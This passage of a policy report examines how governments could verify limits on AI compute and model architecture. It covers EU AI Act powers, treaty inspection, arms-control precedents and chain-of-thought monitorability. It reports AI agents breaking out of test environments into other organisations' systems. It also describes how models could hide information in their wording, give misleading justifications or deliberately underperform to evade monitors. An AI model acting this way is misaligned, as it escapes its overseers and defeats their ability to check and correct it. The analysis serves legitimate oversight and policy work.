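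Some of the more intrusive methods have precedents. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, and Scher suggests doing the same at some AI developers. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state. That state can't refuse, but no member has ever demanded such an inspection.

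A more direct method would be to make chips run only approved models. That would enforce an architectural rule on every monitored chip, even when nobody was watching. The closest precedent is software meant to stop people from copying films and music, which Scher concedes has a poor record. The chips would also have to prove which model they were running, which brings back the problem of trusting the hardware.

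Scher also sees reasons for optimism. Perhaps tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, which is few enough for intelligence agencies to concentrate on. Scher guesses that if governments made the research a crime, the effort going into it would fall to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, but calls the figure speculative. A government could also misuse these powers to spy on its opponents or suppress legitimate research.

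Scher is uncertain how easily countries could verify restrictions on AI research. Secret data centres are the hardest problem, because they could run AI models that come up with new ideas and test those ideas. Today a secret project also needs skilled people, any of whom might reveal it. Once AI systems can do most of the research, such a project will need only chips and a copy of a capable model.

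## What can a national regulator check that a rival state cannot?

A government can more easily regulate companies that sell in its own market because it can order them to hand over documents, fine them for false answers and take their products off sale. A rival state can do none of this, so checking an architecture is much harder for it.

The European Union's AI Act shows the difference because it both sets a compute threshold and requires developers to describe a model's architecture. Developers of the most advanced models have had to comply since August 2025, and the European Commission says its power to enforce those duties began on 2 August 2026.

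### The threshold and the paperwork

The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities", as Ansari explains in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Training such a model is legal but brings extra duties, such as assessing the model's risks and reporting serious incidents.

*Article 52*, in the European Commission's online edition, requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the compute threshold, or of learning that it will. The second condition matters because 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation could perform nearly 5 × 10^25 FLOP in two weeks. Developers have to reserve the chips in advance, and the Act's explanatory notes, in Hannes Snellman's *Recital 112*, give this planning as a reason for early notice.

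The developer supplies the evidence for its own notification. If it does not notify the Commission, the Commission can classify the model itself, but only if it knows the model exists. A developer may also argue that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk because of its "specific characteristics". A company with an unusually readable design might volunteer details of its architecture to make that case.

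Developers must also keep technical documentation, and *Annex XI* (Better Regulation, 2024) requires it to include "the architecture and number of parameters" (parameters are the model's weights). European officials can therefore demand a written answer to the question that outsiders couldn't settle about GPT-6 Astra. But the annex requires this information only "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model", so a company might give a vague answer, such as "transformer", without mentioning how often the layers run.

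*Article 91* of the EU AI Act allows the European Commission to request a model's documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance, with fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading replies. If the replies are insufficient, or if there is a systemic risk to investigate, *Article 92* allows the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for general-purpose AI models, to evaluate the model, but it must first consult a board of member states. The Commission can appoint independent experts and request access to the model by technical means "including source code".

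An inspector with the source code could calculate the model's opaque serial depth. Officials would still have to confirm that the company runs the code it showed them. But they can fine a company that lies, and employees can report the lie through the whistleblower tool that Mätzler mentions in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover and can ask it to withdraw its model from the market. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million. If the company thought it had a one in ten chance of being caught, the expected fine for lying would be at most €60 million, which might not deter it from hiding a design worth billions.

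Neither article gives the Commission a right to question individual engineers or enter a data centre, and a company's lawyers may answer on its behalf.

The Act also covers architecture but doesn't limit it. A company may sell a model with opaque recurrence as long as it documents the design and deals with the risks. The Commission can require measures that reduce risk, which is the closest the Act comes to a limit. Officials might try to use this power against a design that makes a model's reasoning unreadable, but they would have to show that the design itself creates a systemic risk.

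### What the Commission has asked so far

Before August 2026, European officials depended on companies volunteering access to their models. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that the Commission welcomed OpenAI's offer to let it see GPT-5.5 Cyber. Anthropic was under pressure to do the same with its Mythos model. A Commission spokesperson, quoted in IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, said that once its enforcement powers took effect, the Commission would make sure it got access if needed.

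The European Commission sent its first formal requests for information under the EU AI Act on 24 August, according to Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, but Borak had already reported them on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026). According to Mondaq, one set of requests covered security, outside evaluations and how developers monitor models after release, and the other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

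The Commission sent a second round of questions on 6 November, to OpenAI and Anthropic only. AI agents from both companies had broken out of test environments and into other organisations' systems. Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques* reports that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, which models had caused them, what had happened in Europe and how the companies had changed their practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor, as Uuk notes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026). This last question is close to the argument over Astra, and a full answer might have to describe the models' design.

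OpenAI and Anthropic had briefed officials on the first incidents before announcing them, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. But Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, said in November that she lacked an overall picture. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she says that officials learned of some cases from the press and that companies are sometimes unaware of what their agents are doing. A questionnaire may work better for architecture than for behaviour, because a company can't report incidents it has missed but does know how many times its model runs each layer.

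However, the Act may not apply early enough to control a design. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the incidents. Some think it applies only to models already on the market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. A Commission official told the press that the rules don't apply during testing unless the model gets out and affects the EU market. On either reading, a company could experiment with opaque recurrence internally for months before the Act applied.

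In November, Virkkunen still described investigations as a possible next step, though Punto Informatico and others called the October inquiries an investigation. She mentioned no request for source code.

### American states and evaluators inside the company

A US executive order of October 2023 required developers to report large training runs to the federal government, until a new order revoked it in January 2025. A California bill, SB 1047, would have required safety plans for models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, but the governor vetoed it in September 2024.

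A year later, California's narrower Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act kept the 10^26 threshold. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state, but does not require an outside audit. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties on safety plans and incidents. Neither law limits architecture or makes companies publish their designs.

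The Californian law also protects employees who report catastrophic risks. In the earlier example of 50 employees who know about a forbidden design, doubling each person's chance of reporting it from 2% to 4% would raise the chance of at least one report from 64% to 87%. The protection would help only if the design itself broke a rule or created a risk that the law covers.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to accepting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. Embedded evaluators could notice design changes that the yearly interviews Redwood Research proposes would miss. But they learn about the architecture only if the company grants them that access, and the company can end a voluntary arrangement.

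A legal duty would remove that last problem. In the European Commission's *Call for participants*, the AI Office has asked experts for advice on embedded evaluations. Hungary has proposed placing external evaluators in AI laboratories, according to UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*.

### Checking the developer's FLOP figure

Domestic compute rules also rely largely on what developers report. Ansari finds that none of the EU, the US or the UK has set up an independent technical way to verify training compute. Uuk summarises an open letter in which three civil society groups and several researchers and politicians urge the EU to build one.

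Even an honest developer may be unsure what to report. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, ask whether training compute should include compute used to generate synthetic data, or runs that failed and had to restart. Training after the main run once took about 1% of the total, but by 2025 industry observers put it at 10–20%. A model that used 9 × 10^24 FLOP in its main run would exactly reach the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP if later training took 10% of the total, and would exceed it by 12.5% if later training took 20%. A developer near the threshold has a reason to choose whichever counting method keeps it below.

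Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid this problem by regulating companies instead of models, for example once a company's annual spending on AI research or compute passes a set threshold. A regulator could then start from the company's accounts.

If the threshold stays, the regulator can compare the declared figure with cloud records. Reaching 10^25 FLOP takes at least 2.8 million H100-hours at full speed in 16-bit arithmetic, and about 7 million at 40% utilisation. Suppose a company rents all its chips and declares a run of 8 × 10^24 FLOP. If it was billed for only 2 million H100-hours, the run can't have crossed the threshold. If it was billed for 10 million, the declared total implies a utilisation of 22% unless the chips were also doing other work, and the regulator can ask the company which it was.

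Ansari rates how ready this and four other kinds of monitoring are:

| Check | Readiness | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud billing records | Usable now | Miss chips that the developer owns |
| Software that recognises training | Usable now in cooperative data centres | Owners may disguise the work |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Near-term | Customers can divide work among providers |
| Electricity readings | Usable now for rough estimates | Can't separate training from other heavy computing |
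| FLOP counters on the chip | Needs research and development | Nobody has built a tamper-resistant version |

H100s already contain counters that track FLOP, and a regulator could use them where the owner cooperates. But chipmakers designed these counters to find faults, and an owner can access them through the firmware. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop proper metering, and another four years to get it into enough chips. In the meantime, a domestic regulator could rely on billing records, but a treaty verifier couldn't. Ansari concludes that the mechanisms treaties need most are the least mature.

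Domestic checks can also face legal challenges. Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024), in *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, expect companies to resist monitoring built into their chips, and point to Apple's refusal in 2016 to help the FBI unlock a suspect's iPhone. The FBI paid someone else to break into the phone before a court heard the dispute, so the case never settled whether the government could force a company to cooperate.

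### How much of compute's advantage remains

For a declared model on a regulated market, compute is only a little easier to verify than architecture. The developer reports both to the regulator, which can fine the developer for lying about either. If the law entitles the regulator to see the code, the regulator doesn't need a proof that protects the developer's secrets.

Compute limits are still easier to check than architecture limits because other organisations also have records of compute use, such as a cloud provider's bills. FLOP are probably also easier to define than architectural properties. Ball and Ramakrishnan criticise compute thresholds, but they think a less familiar technical property could be even harder to specify in law.

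The European Commission has influence over OpenAI and Anthropic, even though they are foreign companies, because they want to sell in Europe. A rival state can't influence a military laboratory in the same way, because the laboratory has no turnover to fine and no product to withdraw from the market.

China and the United States could not simply accept the findings of each other's regulators. A domestic regulator assumes that a company may cheat and that the state wants to catch it. Under a treaty, the state itself may cheat, and it may control the regulator, the courts and what happens to whistleblowers. An American cloud provider's bills give a US regulator independent evidence about a company that rents its chips, but China would have no reason to think the bills were independent of the US government.

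Some evidence about compute is outside the suspected state's control, such as satellite images and a Taiwanese manufacturer's production records. There is no comparable outside record of a model's design, so limits on architecture are harder to verify than limits on compute, and the difference is greater for a rival state than for a national regulator.

Inspectors could narrow that gap, but only if the rival state agreed to admit them. Bernabei and colleagues count seven years from the first American proposal for international control of nuclear material to the speech that started serious talks, three more to negotiate the IAEA's statute, and one more before it took effect. They concluded in 2024 that the main constraint on regulating compute was political, not technological. This fairly describes domestic rules, because source code and billing records already exist, but a treaty would also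 need metering and other equipment that nobody has finished building.

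## Does being easier to verify make compute the better thing to limit?

Compute may be easier to verify than architecture and still be the wrong thing to limit. It is only a proxy for danger, because people fear what the finished model might do. An architectural rule can target the feature that worries them, such as reasoning nobody can read.

Scher and colleagues largely accept this objection to their own draft treaty. They would prefer to limit training according to what the finished model can do, but nobody can confidently predict that, so they settle for compute as "an available proxy". *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) defends limiting compute on similar grounds. A large training run needs chips, power and coordination, so it can produce evidence before the model is finished. But Daley doesn't expect compute to remain a good proxy, partly because reasoning models can gain new abilities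 by using more compute when they answer, without another training run.

### Architecture is a proxy too

A ban on opaque recurrence is closer to its target, but nobody objects to loops for their own sake either. The worry is that a monitor will miss a model's bad intentions. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, list five conditions that have to hold before reading a chain of thought is worth the effort:

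- The model writes a chain of thought and needs it for hard problems.
- People can read it.
- It reflects the calculation the model actually performed.
- A monitor that reads it catches harmful behaviour.
- The monitor does better with it than by watching the model's actions alone.

An architectural rule protects only the first condition. A model with a permitted design can still settle on an answer and then write a plausible justification for it, or hide information in its choice of words.

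Developers other than OpenAI have also reported a decline. Davies and Bearman note that Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its Mythos models, and that Google DeepMind calls its Gemini 4 Argon "more challenging" to monitor than earlier models, though still legible. If those companies used ordinary transformers, a ban on loops would have prevented neither problem, but outsiders can't tell whether they did because they don't know the designs.

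A readable chain of thought also has to be monitored to be useful. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI has said that its chain-of-thought monitoring would probably have caught them, but it wasn't running.

A model could also be dangerous while reasoning in plain English. A rule meant to keep models readable doesn't cover that danger, but Scher and colleagues want to prevent superintelligence of any design. For their purpose, a FLOP cap has an advantage over a ban on particular designs because it also restricts designs nobody has thought of yet.

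### What arms control counted, and what it left out

Arms control negotiators have often limited what they could count. In SALT I, signed in 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union froze the number of launchers for their strategic ballistic missiles. Each side could count the other's silos by satellite, and both agreed not to interfere with the other's monitoring. But the agreement didn't limit how many warheads each missile carried. Both countries added more, so the number of launchers became a poor guide to how many targets each side could destroy. SALT I didn't cause this increase, since the United States had started adding warheads before 1972.

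Similarly, developers under a FLOP cap will try to get more out of each FLOP, and opaque recurrence is one way they might do it.

The two countries eventually limited both quantities. START I, signed in 1991, allowed each side 6,000 deployed warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers. Inspectors made hundreds of site visits in its first few years, which would have been hard to imagine in 1972. This is a precedent for starting with a limit that can be verified by satellite and later adding one that requires more intrusive inspection, though the second step took 19 years.

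The 1963 test ban left out underground tests, which were hard to verify. Seismologists couldn't always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so a complete ban would have needed inspections. Daley recounts that Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year while Washington wanted seven. This was one of several disagreements, and the treaty the two sides signed ended American and Soviet tests in the atmosphere but let them continue underground. In 1974 the two governments agreed to cap underground tests at 150 kilotons.

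Three and seven were both political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, not seismologists' calculations. Opponents of a complete ban also exploited a real technical problem. A cheat could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large enough cavern, but estimates of how well this worked depended on uncertain assumptions about the rock and the construction, and opponents could choose the assumptions most favourable to the cheat. A government that disliked a limit on architecture could argue in much the same way about hidden models, since some clusters will always be too small to find.

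Other treaties have limited the feature that caused concern. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned most missiles of a certain range because they left little warning time. It allowed inspectors to watch the gates of former missile factories for 13 years, weighing vehicles and sometimes X-raying them. This worked because missiles are large and have to leave the factory by road or rail. Similar inspections would not detect a new AI architecture, which an engineer can send by email.

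The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe offer a more general explanation for why some technologies are easier to limit. As Daley summarises their 2023 argument, it depends on how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian uses, and on how deeply the technology is built into ordinary industry. Missile silos are easier to limit because they are recognisably military and largely separate from civilian industry. Biotechnology is harder to limit because the same fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or a biological weapon.

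Daley places frontier compute between the two. A large cluster is easy to recognise, but it may serve customers, researchers and the military at once. Architecture looks more like the fermenter, since a forbidden design can run on the same chips as a permitted one.

This helps explain why limits on architecture are hard to verify, but it doesn't show whether they are worth having. States banned biological weapons without any formal way to check compliance, presumably because they thought a weak ban on the right thing was better than no ban.

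### How fast a FLOP limit wears out

Better algorithms do to a FLOP cap what extra warheads did to SALT I. If the FLOP needed for a given capability fall by a factor *g* each year, the time for the requirement to fall from C₁ to C₂ is:

**years = log(C₁ ÷ C₂) ÷ log *g***

Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that *g* is about 3. At that rate, a capability that needed 10^25 FLOP would need only 10^24, the draft treaty's ceiling, after about 2.1 years. If *g* were 6, the same drop would take about 1.3 years.

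| Yearly gain in efficiency | Years for a 10^25 FLOP capability to need 10^24 | Years for a 10^27 FLOP capability to need 10^24 | Years until one H100 can do what took 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 3.3 | 10.0 | 4.0 |
| Threefold | 2.1 | 6.3 | 2.5 |
| Sixfold | 1.3 | 3.9 | 1.5 |

Only the threefold row uses a published estimate. The other rows show how much the answer changes if that estimate is wrong. The estimate dates from March 2024, before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, so it excludes what developers have since gained from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. It also averages many innovations, some of which help large models much more than small ones, so the rate near a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP may differ from the rate at the frontier.

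The last column matters because the draft leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. To keep unmonitored clusters from becoming more dangerous, the technical body that runs the treaty would have to lower that limit every year, reaching a single chip after two and a half years. Scher and colleagues conclude that, without limits on research, only a draconian verification system could last more than a few years. Eventually, ordinary consumer computers would be dangerous.

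The middle column matters for verification because a regulator who wanted to hold capabilities steady would have to cut the compute limit to a third of its level every year. A limit that started at 10^27 FLOP would fall to 10^24, which is much harder to verify, in a little over six years. By then compute would have lost most of its verification advantage inside large data centres. If the regulator left the limit at 10^27, checking would stay easy, but the permitted models would become more capable every year.

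Progress can also come in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer alone cut the FLOP needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to roughly two years of average progress. The next jump could also come from a new architecture. In an informal poll of technical AI safety researchers, the median guess was that neuralese would make models ten times as efficient by the time AI reaches general human-level ability. The guesses varied enormously, and nobody has shown that neuralese works at scale. But a tenfold gain would at once cut the compute needed for a capability from 10^25 FLOP to 10^24.

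Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) uses the Chinese company DeepSeek as evidence that developers can get around hardware limits with better algorithms. This is a stronger argument against relying on export controls than against a treaty with a low compute limit. Scher and colleagues put DeepSeek-V3's training run at 3 × 10^24 FLOP, three times their proposed limit, so an enforced treaty would have forbidden it. At the average rate of algorithmic progress, though, developers could have trained an equally capable model within the limit a year later.

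### A treaty that limits research as well

To slow this erosion, Scher and colleagues would restrict research on better methods of training general-purpose AI, distributed training, kinds of AI other than machine learning, and improvements to AI chips. The technical body in their draft treaty would classify such work as either banned or controlled, meaning that governments monitor it. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal as long as it didn't advance general capabilities.

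Governments would check compliance mainly by watching people. The draft proposes interviewing researchers, tracking where they work, placing American and Chinese auditors inside high-risk organisations, and offering asylum to whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development.

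An imperfect research ban could still be useful. If it cut the yearly gain in efficiency from threefold to 1.3-fold, a tenfold fall in the compute required would take nearly nine years instead of two. A sudden jump is the greater danger, because one innovation as large as the transformer would equal more than seven years of gains at the slower rate. Scher and colleagues admit that work on new kinds of AI might take only a few researchers and ordinary hardware. A project like that is about the hardest kind for an intelligence agency to find.

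The draft also restricts architectures. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP could use only techniques on an approved list, and the draft counts architectures among the methods of AI development. Developers would have to submit their training code and data for review, and then on-site inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve each run in writing.

An approved list of architectures makes the problem of definition easier, because inspectors only have to decide whether a design is on the list rather than recognise every design that might be dangerous. The list would, however, need to specify how many times a permitted transformer may run its layers.

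But the list applies only to training, so owners could keep running models from before the treaty, whatever their design. The draft defines training as a process that changes a model's weights, so raising the number of loops in a finished model wouldn't count as training. The list would slow the arrival of more powerful designs, which is its purpose, but would do little to keep models' reasoning readable.

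The treaty would also depend on its two most important members, the United States and China, continuing to agree. The director of the technical body could lower the FLOP ceiling in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council, initially made up of those two countries, approved it. Short-notice inspections of suspected sites would also need the council's consensus. As written, either country could apparently block an inspection of its own territory, leaving the other to rely on its intelligence services.

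In 2025, Scher and colleagues thought the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it then, but they expected new methods to weaken it the longer governments waited.

### What readable reasoning costs

People who mainly want to keep models readable have a different problem, which Delaney, Guest and Araujo call the "monitorability tax" in *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*. The tax is what a developer loses by keeping its models monitorable, set against what society gains. They think its size determines what kind of agreement is needed. If it is small, companies may be able to coordinate voluntarily. If it is larger, governments may have to pass laws, and they may also need an international agreement if companies could escape those laws by moving their research abroad.

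Nobody knows how large the tax is. If the poll's median guess of tenfold is right, a company that obeyed the rule would need ten times as much compute as a company that cheated. A FLOP cap would prevent the honest company from making up the difference by buying more chips.

A ban could also backfire if it held for a few years and then collapsed. Companies would have built much larger data centres in the meantime and could suddenly use them all to train the newly permitted designs. A FLOP cap would reduce this risk, as long as it didn't collapse too.

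Delaney and colleagues recommend steps that make sense whatever the tax turns out to be. They say developers should test how easily others can monitor their models and publish the results. They also say governments should prepare to verify a future rule, and researchers should look for ways to monitor new architectures in case attempts to preserve the old ones fail.

### Limiting outcomes instead of designs

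A rule could also set a standard for the finished model, whatever its design. The online debate about banning neuralese began in August 2026 with a proposal of this kind. Companies would not use a model, even internally, unless tests showed that their monitors would catch it misbehaving. The monitors could use any method the company used in practice, including tools that interpret the model's internal state.

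The proposal's author thought that both sides of the neuralese argument should be able to accept such a rule. If neuralese makes models harder to monitor, the tests ought to show it, and if researchers learn to read a model's internal numbers, there is no reason to forbid the design. The rule would also apply when reinforcement learning makes the text unreadable without any change to the architecture. A company that failed the tests could improve its monitors or go back to its previous design.

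Supporters of an architectural rule replied that going back means repeating a very expensive training run, so they expected companies to patch a failed model until it passed. Another objection was that the tests cover only the kinds of misbehaviour someone has thought of, while people reading a chain of thought sometimes notice things they weren't looking for.

The evidence might also arrive too late. Suppose the length of task that models can do without written reasoning doubles every 12 months with the old design and every eight months with the new one. If both start at three minutes, after two years the old design reaches 12 minutes and the new one reaches 24. Estimates for GPT-6 Astra ranged from eight minutes to an hour, so a twofold difference could easily go unnoticed. By the time the difference was obvious, the company might have built several generations of models on the new design.

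One reply was that it is easier to talk a company out of a design once there is clear evidence of harm than to ban the design on suspicion. The other side agreed that evidence helps but doubted that anyone could produce it before the company had trained the model.

Astra gives some support to the sceptics. OpenAI released the model even though its own tests showed a substantial decline in monitorability. Davies and Bearman conclude that reputational pressure may not be enough to keep models monitorable. But OpenAI was under no binding rule about test results, so its decision doesn't show how a company would behave if a bad result legally prevented a release.

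The participants also discussed a softer version, in which companies publish the results but don't have to reach a pass mark. Companies would then have less reason to fight over the method, and could include experimental tests that are too unreliable to block a release. The industry has moved some way towards this. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents leading AI developers, calls for standard tests in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), with developers publishing the results in model cards. Davies and Bearman audited OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and found that none of the three reports on all five conditions in their list, although each condition is covered by at least one of them. The companies use different tests, so outsiders can't easily compare the results.

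Testing outcomes doesn't avoid the secrecy problem. Davies and Bearman want qualified outsiders to see the raw chain of thought and relevant architectural details, because otherwise nobody can confirm that the model needs to write its reasoning down. They report that Anthropic would generally try to share architectural information with outside evaluators when it is highly relevant to a risk assessment, but sees a high risk of leaks. An outcome rule may therefore require as much access as an architectural rule, and the parties also have to agree on the tests.

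### Which rules work together

Each kind of rule has gaps, and two rules protect each other only if their gaps are in different places.

| Rule | When the developer knows whether it complies | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP cap | Before training | Better algorithms; more compute during use |
| Ban on a design | Before training | Unreadable or misleading text from a permitted design; models that are openly dangerous |
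| Test of the finished model | After training | Misbehaviour that nobody tests for; models that deliberately underperform |

A ban on a design and a test of the finished model work well together. The ban removes one of the main threats to readable reasoning before a company spends money on the model, and the test can catch problems with other causes. Sheffield and colleagues similarly describe opaque serial depth as a complement to measuring monitorability directly. But both rules apply only to models the verifier knows about, so they suit companies under the same regulator and would give a state little protection against a rival's secret model.

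A FLOP cap and a ban on efficient new designs cover more together than either does alone. The ban protects the cap from a sudden jump in efficiency, and the cap limits what anyone can do with a forbidden design. Some of the verification work also overlaps, because inspectors who review the code of large training runs can check the architecture at the same time. But each rule increases the reward for breaking the other, since a developer with limited compute gains more from a better design and one with an inferior design gains more from hidden chips. Early experiments on a few chips still escape both rules.

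Adding a broad research ban, as in MIRI's draft, closes more of that gap in theory, but the ban is the hardest part to check. The cap then lasts only as long as governments can stop a few researchers from developing a good idea and testing it on unmonitored hardware.

To verify an architectural treaty, the verifier would need access to developers' code, and without compute verification it still couldn't rule out secret models.

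The proxy objection is weaker when compute only determines who gets inspected. If a threshold wrongly catches a harmless model, the developer loses some time but can still train it. The EU AI Act uses its threshold in roughly this way. Daley considers an agreement in which the United States and China would declare training runs above a certain size and let each other monitor them, with no ceiling on how large the runs could be. This would give each side warning without restraining either, so it would not satisfy anyone who thinks the next model might be catastrophic. Dangerous runs below the declaration threshold would also go undeclared.

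Chatham House suggests combining three layers of control: compute thresholds, limits on who can use a model and for what, and identity checks on people who reach frontier systems through the cloud. If each layer independently missed 30% of violations, all three together would miss less than 3%. But the layers may not be independent, because an efficient algorithm running on a few privately owned chips would evade both the compute threshold and the cloud check. If those two layers always failed together, the combined system would miss 9%.

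Extra rules also require more access for inspectors, which makes an agreement harder to accept politically. Daley describes a cycle in which fear of espionage leads a state to withhold data, the missing data raises doubts about compliance, and politicians use those doubts to demand more intrusive checks. A package that covers chips, code, test results and researchers would give each side many more chances to learn the other's secrets, and give opponents in both countries more reasons to reject it. In the 1963 nuclear test ban talks, the United States and the Soviet Union couldn't even agree on whether to allow three inspections a year or seven.
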